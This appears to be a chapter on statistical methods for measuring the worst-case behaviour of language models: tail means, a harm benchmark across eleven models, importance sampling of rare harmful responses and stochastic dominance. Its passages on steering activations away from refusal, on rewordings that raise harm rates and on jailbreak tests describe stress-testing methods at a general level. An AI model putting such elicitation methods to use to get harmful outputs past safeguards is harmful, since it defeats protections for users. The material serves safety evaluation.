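Ties need some care. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which 4% of results score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% consists of all the 0s and enough of the 0.5s to make up the remaining 6%, so the tail mean is 0.06 × 0.5/0.10 = 0.3. The general formula is

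tail mean = q − (average of max(q − X, 0))/α

where X is a score, α is the share in the tail and q is the α quantile. Here q is 0.5 and the average shortfall below it is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which again gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.3.

Averaging every score at or below the quantile, a common shortcut, can give a badly wrong tail mean on a judge's scale. If 97% of responses score 5 and 3% score 1, the 10% quantile is 5, so the shortcut averages all the responses and gives 4.88 instead of the correct 3.8.

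The same example shows a limit of tail means. When the share of responses below the top score is smaller than α, the tail contains every imperfect response and some perfect ones. Bourigault and colleagues prove that the ordinary mean then determines the tail mean. On a five-point scale, the tail mean is 5 − (5 − mean)/α. If two variants both earn a 5 on more than 90% of responses, comparing their worst 10% gives the same ranking as comparing their means. Getting different information requires looking at a smaller share, such as the worst 1%.

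### Tail means for eleven models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made the tail mean their main measure of social harm. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one response to each. Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The researchers combined the judges' scores with a formula that leans towards the harshest judge, then combined the four resulting harm scores, h₁ to h₄, into a "log-risk":

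L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

Higher values are worse here. A response with 0.5 on all four dimensions has a log-risk of 2.8, and one with 0.9 on all four has 9.2. The tail mean is the average log-risk on each model's worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. The researchers also ranked the 11 models on each prompt and averaged the ranks. Results for eight of the models were:

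| Model | Average log-risk | Worst 5% | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 5.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 5.14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 6.62 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 8.27 |

The 11 models fall in almost the same order whether they are sorted by tail mean, average or average rank. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places between the tail-mean and average orders, which are otherwise identical. The tail-mean and average-rank orders differ by two swaps of neighbouring models.

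Abhishek and colleagues' figures don't support their stronger conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In every pair whose tail means differ by more than a factor of two, the averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. They also present GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where the tail changes the decision, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models' tail means runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so even their order in the tail is uncertain.

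The study is therefore weak evidence that tail means change which model an evaluator would choose. But its 11 models differed greatly in overall safety, and tail means are more likely to change the choice between two variants with nearly equal averages.

The tail mean was also less precise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval extended about 7% either side of the average but about 20% either side of the tail mean. Abhishek and colleagues could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by their tail means, without correcting for multiple comparisons. With Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, they could separate 48 pairs even after a correction. They sensibly recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of relying on an exact ranking.

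The choice of scale also affected the results. The combined harm score lies between 0 and 1 before logarithms are taken, and on that scale 10 of the 11 models have tail means between 0.96 and 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tail mean is slightly worse than Qwen3-235B's on the 0-to-1 scale but slightly better on the logarithmic scale. Comparing the models by a quantile would rank them the same way on both scales, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the responses.

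### Failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling

A benchmark that takes one response per prompt may contain no severe failures at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any special tricks to get around refusals. They first took the single response that each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 responses to each request:

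| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to judge errors. If a judge wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never produced one. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that this judge makes such errors less often, at least on Olmo's responses.

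Estimating such small probabilities by sampling directly from the model takes many responses. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws responses from a different model that misbehaves more often and corrects for the difference. They create this unsafe model by shifting the original model's internal activations away from refusal. To correct for the difference, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

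Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe model gives it with probability 0.1. A sample of 500 from the unsafe model contains about 50 such responses. Each counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001. In the experiments, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models but outside evaluators usually can't.

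The wording of a request had a large effect on how likely a model was to give a harmful response. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful responses. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Because 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, chance may explain some of the increase, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

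An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior in deployment, but estimates for many wordings can help predict it. If F(t) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most t, the chance that n new requests include at least one above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. If 1% of requests are above t, 100 new requests will include at least one of them 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. They split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question probably fell in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting responses to new topics.

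Tasks with several steps present a different sampling problem, because most complete runs never reach the step where a severe failure begins. Bourigault and colleagues start with a small pilot and estimate how much the uncertainty at each step affects the tail mean. A step with effect σ and n samples adds σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is smallest when each step's n is proportional to its σ. If two steps have effects of 1 and 3, giving the second three-quarters of the samples reduces the variance by 20% compared with an equal split.

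When language models reviewed financial questions in six steps, a cautious version of this method had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than that of complete runs using the same amount of computation. The method works only if evaluators can restart the task from a chosen step.

### Worst attempts and worst samples

Developers already use tail measures for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, such as translations or misleading instructions. Its main measure was a tail mean called Goodness@0.1, the average safety score on the most harmful 10% of attempts, as graded by a model. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it takes the worst 10% within each question, or about two variations, or from all 1,200 or so attempts together.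 Taking it within each question would show how each one fares under its most effective attacks, while a few very dangerous questions could determine the score if all attempts are pooled.

Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff attributed most of this gap to grading errors, a judgement that is more credible because it favours a competitor. One jailbreak was a question about how a landlord could hide discriminatory motives from prospective tenants. The grader accepted Sonnet 4's flat refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants.

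Tail measures magnify such errors because responses wrongly marked unsafe end up in the tail. If a grader scored 3% of a perfectly safe model's responses as 0, the mean would fall from 1 to 0.97, but Goodness@0.1, calculated over all attempts, would fall to 0.70.

Another approach is to sample several responses to each prompt and keep the worst. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on racially biased conversations about photographs. They then asked it unrelated questions about images, and a judge scored three responses to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, where higher is worse. In their main setting, the worst response to each question scored 70.7 on average, compared with 55.2 across all three responses.

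The choice of measure changed the measured level of misalignment but not the conclusions. With either measure, misalignment increased with the number of parameters that fine-tuning could change, and it was higher for questions with images than for text alone. Every comparison involved large differences in overall misalignment, so the two measures might still disagree when the differences are smaller.

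The worst of three responses is also a fairly mild measure of the tail. About half the time, it comes from outside the worst 21% of the responses the model could give to that prompt. Taking more samples also tends to turn up a worse response, so evaluators must take the same number from each variant.

### Comparing all the tails at once

A tail mean requires someone to choose the share in the tail, and a developer might choose the one that makes a new variant look best. Stochastic dominance avoids this by comparing the whole distribution. There are two main versions:

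- B dominates A in the first order if every quantile of B is at least as high as the same quantile of A. This is essentially the alternative hypothesis that Mann and Whitney considered.
- B dominates A in the second order if every tail mean of B, from the worst sliver up to the worst 100%, is at least as high as A's.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Anyone who prefers higher scores should choose a variant that dominates in the first order. Second-order dominance is enough for anyone who is also averse to risk, meaning they value an improvement at the bottom of the scale more than an equal improvement at the top. A variant that dominates in the second order can't have a lower mean, because the worst 100% of scores is the whole distribution.

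In Example 1, A dominates B in the first order. In Example 2, neither variant dominates the other in the first order, because B's low quantiles are lower than A's and its high quantiles are higher. But A dominates B in the second order, because the tail mean of the worst share p is −1 + p for A and −5 + 5p for B, so A's is higher for every p below 1 and the two are equal at p = 1. We couldn't see this from the medians, the means or θ, because the medians and means are equal and θ is 1/2.

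The two variants at the start of this section are another example. B dominates A in the second order, although θ favours A.

With real data, the curves of two variants often cross, if only by chance. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) therefore measure how far a pair is from dominance. For second-order dominance, they multiply each tail mean by its share p, subtract one variant's curve from the other's and square the gaps. The violation ratio for "A dominates B" is the fraction of the total squared gap that comes from values of p where B is ahead. It is 0 if A dominates completely and 1 if B does.

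To rank several models, they average each model's violation ratios against all the others and put the model with the lowest average first. They use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty and test whether two models' averages differ. This method doesn't require choosing a quantile or setting a limit on acceptable violation.

They applied the method to 5,000 samples from a set of instructions, combining eight automatic measures into one score per response. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by both first-order and second-order dominance, but sixth by mean win rate, which is based on how often a model beats the others. Because both orders ranked it low, this is better evidence against win rates than for second-order dominance in particular.

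A model with a low violation ratio can still do much worse than its rival in the worst cases. Suppose A's quantiles are 40 points below B's in the worst 1% and one point above B's everywhere else. The violation ratio for "A dominates B" is about 0.24, so the method ranks A above B, even though someone worried about severe failures would choose B. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the differences are, and a model's average ratio depends on which other models are in the comparison.

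### Are tail measures too noisy and too dependent on the test?

A tail mean uses only a fraction of the scores, so it needs more data. The earlier sample-size calculation for quantiles, with normal distributions 0.3 standard deviations apart and an 80% chance of detection, gives these approximate figures for the mean and for tail means:

| Quantity compared | Scores per variant |
|---|---|
| Mean | 175 |
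| Tail mean, worst 10% | 650 |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | 1,060 |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 3,700 |

A pure shift is an unfavourable case for comparing tail means, because the tail moves no further than the centre. If training changes the tail more than the centre, fewer scores are enough. In Example 1, with 200 scores from each variant, the difference between the tail means for the worst 10% is 3.6, with a standard error of about 0.13. When failures are rare, importance sampling can also reduce the number of scores needed. If the interval is still wide, the evaluation doesn't establish which variant has the worse tail, even if it estimates the median precisely.

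A more serious objection is that the scores depend on the judge, as OpenAI's experience shows. In *SHARP*, leaving out one judge had a limited effect on the rankings. When Abhishek and colleagues left out GPT-5.1, the order of the models stayed the same, and leaving out either of the other two judges reversed three of the 55 pairs of models. But two of the three judges were also among the models being tested, and all three could make the same mistakes.

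One practical advantage of tail measures is that people can read the responses that determine the result, since the worst 5% of 901 responses is only about 45 per model. Reading them catches responses that the judge wrongly rated as harmful, but it misses harmful ones that the judge rated as safe, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest.

Every measure depends on the choice of prompts, but adding easy prompts can hide a difference in tail means. In the example at the start of this section, the tail means for the worst 10% were 1 for A and 4 for B. Suppose an evaluator adds 300 easy prompts on which both variants always score 5. The worst 10% now contains 40 responses instead of ten. For A, these are ten 1s and thirty 5s, and for B, they are forty 4s, so both tail means are 4, even though the number of severe failures hasn't changed. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing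 the prompt set in advance and reporting a separate tail mean for each category of prompt.
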